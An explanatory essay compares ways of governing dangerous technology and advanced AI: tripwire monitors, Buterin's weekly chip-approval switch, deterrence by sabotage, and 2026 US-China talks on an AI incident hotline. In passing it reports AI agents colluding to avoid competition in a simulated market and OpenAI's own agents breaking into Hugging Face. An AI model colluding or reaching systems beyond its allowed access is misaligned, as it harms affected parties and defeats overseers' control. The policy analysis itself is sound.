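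A central guard can become dangerous even if it isn't malicious at the start. If it has a 1% chance each year of falling into the wrong hands, the chance that this happens within 50 years is about 39%. A dictator who controlled a surveillance system like the panopticon could also use it to find everyone who wanted to remove him.

Outsiders can also hijack powers meant for protection. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders tapped about a hundred mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. They used interception functions that the equipment's maker had included for lawful police wiretaps. A worldwide monitoring system would be a much more valuable target.

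Bostrom accepts that strong policing and global governance could lead to tyranny, but he says this danger has to be weighed against the danger of having no protection. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, a 39% chance of tyranny over 50 years might be better than near-certain devastation. This is a serious argument once such a weapon is known to exist, but it is much weaker while the weapon is hypothetical, because the surveillance would be real. He suggests that society could prepare these measures in advance and use them only if needed, but a dictator would then only have to switch them on.

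Dispersed systems can fail if their members collude, as AI agents did in the simulated market where firms avoided competing. They can also fail if the members share a flaw, which is likely if most of them are copies of a few models.

Ethereum shows that the ability to cooperate against a threat is closely related to the ability to collude. In 2016, a thief exploited a faulty program running on the network and diverted about $60 million. Most participants then adopted a new version of the network in which the theft had not happened. That helped the victims, but Peterson and colleagues call it a terrible precedent because it proved that enough participants acting together could override rules everyone had expected to be fixed.

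Dispersal fails completely if one actor can win before the others respond. Peterson and colleagues admit they have no simple answer. Even if nobody wants a war, each side may attack first because it fears another will. They call this a Hobbesian trap, and it is the same problem as Bostrom's safe first strike.

### Monitoring that stays closed until a tripwire

Peterson and colleagues are closer to Bostrom on surveillance than their general argument suggests. They think that preventing biological attacks would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state carries out. They cite the illegal drug trade, which operates on a huge scale despite decades of policing, as evidence that current methods aren't enough. They disagree with Bostrom mainly about who should control the monitoring.

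They compare three kinds of surveillance. In top-down surveillance, the government watches everyone, which invites abuse. In mutual surveillance, citizens also watch the government, which could limit abuse but would destroy privacy. They prefer a network of automatic monitors that reveal nothing to people unless the data meets criteria, known as tripwires, that everyone agreed on in advance.

A monitor in a laboratory could keep an encrypted record of all the work done there. Its software would compare this work with a published list of forbidden activities. If it found a match, it would alert inspectors and unlock only the relevant records. The laboratory's rivals would learn nothing about its other research. To stop one government from unlocking records by itself, the designers could split the key among seven countries and require any four to agree, as with threshold signatures.

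For the most dangerous future technologies, Peterson and colleagues propose that the monitors also watch one another and act physically against any that malfunction. The whole system would hold "an effective monopoly of force", although no single member would. Its design would be open to inspection, and all the countries involved would switch it on at the same time, so that none could use it against the others first.

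One early attempt at something similar was ThinThread, a programme that William Binney started while he was a senior official at the US National Security Agency. It filtered and encrypted data about individuals, and officials could decrypt someone's data only if a judge found probable cause to link that person to a serious crime. According to Peterson and colleagues, the agency cancelled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked these protections.

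That history suggests the proposal's main weakness: even if the encryption is unbreakable, the people who run the system can replace it or change the tripwires. They will be under most pressure to do so just after an attack. Requiring four of seven countries to approve any change would help, unless their governments all panic at the same time.

Tripwires also catch only what their designers could describe in advance. A list of known pathogens won't match a new one, and DNA screeners have the same difficulty with redesigned proteins. Citizens can check what the system searches for only if the criteria are public, but attackers can then avoid matching them. The monitors also need to be extremely secure, because a flaw that let someone read the data when no tripwire had been triggered would turn the network into the top-down surveillance it was meant to replace.

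### A coalition, and a shared switch

Some proposals divide power among a few governments instead of giving it to one or to everybody. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), Philip Zelikow, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny propose a coalition security enterprise led by the United States and its allies. They think governments need to assess the worst an enemy could do with advanced AI, and can't leave this to companies' safety tests, which focus on the companies' own products. The coalition would then prepare defences with the private companies that have most of the expertise.

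A coalition can pool intelligence and computing power, and its members may notice if one of them starts to misuse its AI systems. But they may be unable to stop it. If the United States supplied most of the models and chips, its allies would have little power over an American leader who used those systems against the public. The coalition would also leave out China, the country most able to build rival systems, and might give it a reason to build them faster.

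Buterin has proposed a narrower central power that would include rivals. In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), he suggests equipping industrial-scale AI chips to stop working unless three international bodies sign a new approval every week. Each approval would cover all chips, so the bodies couldn't switch off only one country's. He thinks this could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency, giving society time to prepare.

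Because all three bodies must approve, any one of them can shut down the chips. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing in a given year, the chance of a wrongful shutdown that year is about 14%. If two approvals were enough, the chance would fall to 0.7%, but two captured bodies could then keep the chips running during a real emergency. Under either rule, the bodies can only stop the chips, which makes them much less useful to a dictator than a surveillance network would be.

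### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping power divided among the leading states through mutual threats. A state that made an all-out attempt to build AI far more capable than people would endanger every state if it lost control of the system, and might be able to dominate the others if it kept control. Its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project in either case, so they don't need to know whether the danger comes from the AI or from its owners.

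Hendrycks and colleagues call this threat of sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return. Sabotage might begin with covert hacking that spoils a model's training. If that failed, a state might physically attack the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat alone will stop anyone from trying to dominate. They think the leading AI states are already in this position, but that keeping it stable will take work. They recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

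Hendrycks and colleagues would not extend this balance to everyone. Terrorists may not respond to threats, so they want states to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, as states already do with uranium. The strategy therefore combines dispersal among a few powerful states with strict control over everyone else.

Critics doubt that the nuclear comparison holds. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND point out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this strategy requires a state to strike before its rival has attacked anyone. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but nobody knows exactly when an AI project becomes intolerable, so states may disagree. A state that expects sabotage may also strike first.

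In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states may not see enough of their rivals' progress, so they could miss a dangerous project or react to a harmless one. Suppose a state watches 100 large AI projects, one of which is a real attempt at dominance. If its spies have an 80% chance of flagging the real attempt and a 5% chance of flagging each harmless project, only about 14% of its alarms would be correct. If the state acted on every alarm, it would sabotage about six harmless projects for each dangerous one. OpenAI took a week after the break-in at Hugging Face to identify its own agents as the cause, so a foreign intelligence service might do much worse.

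Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined state. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq started a secret weapons programme with far more money and staff (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, *Revisiting Osirak*, 2011). An AI project could similarly move underground or spread across many sites.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't need perfect information or an exact line, and that the alternatives are worse. Nuclear powers managed with vague lines during the Cold War, though they came close to war by mistake. The best part of the strategy is probably its call for transparency, which states could adopt without accepting the rest. Transparency would reduce false alarms whether or not anyone threatens sabotage.

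### The talks between the United States and China

The US and China, the two leading AI powers, began to discuss some of this in 2026. The Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, led a first round of talks on AI between their governments in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. At a summit in Washington later that week, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to make the dialogue regular and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". China uses the usual term but says it respects the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports.

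The channel could help identify who is behind an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A quick message could prevent retaliation, but only if the receiving government has some reason to believe it, since a state that had planned the attack would send the same message.

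Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that the channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree when to notify each other (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Without domestic reporting, a government may have nothing to pass on. In the Medicare case, OpenAI recorded the breach 54 days after it happened, so a hotline between the governments would have carried no warning of it for at least that long.

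Chinese officials apparently wanted to discuss similar questions in November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people involved in the negotiations. It lists three topics: how to classify risks, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and how to involve more countries. China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Trump, by contrast, has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

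Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026), wants them to go further and discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account, but they announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries.

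The most specific result came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human was involved. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained by 28 November how the agreement would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies the evidence and decides, or that an officer approves a machine's recommendation within seconds.

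UDN reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would be on 27 November, but it is unclear whether officials met that day. At the start of December, the two countries had agreed in principle to a hotline but had not publicly defined what counts as an incident. They also had an unwritten understanding about military AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The presidents' next chance to settle more is the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, where they are expected to meet, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
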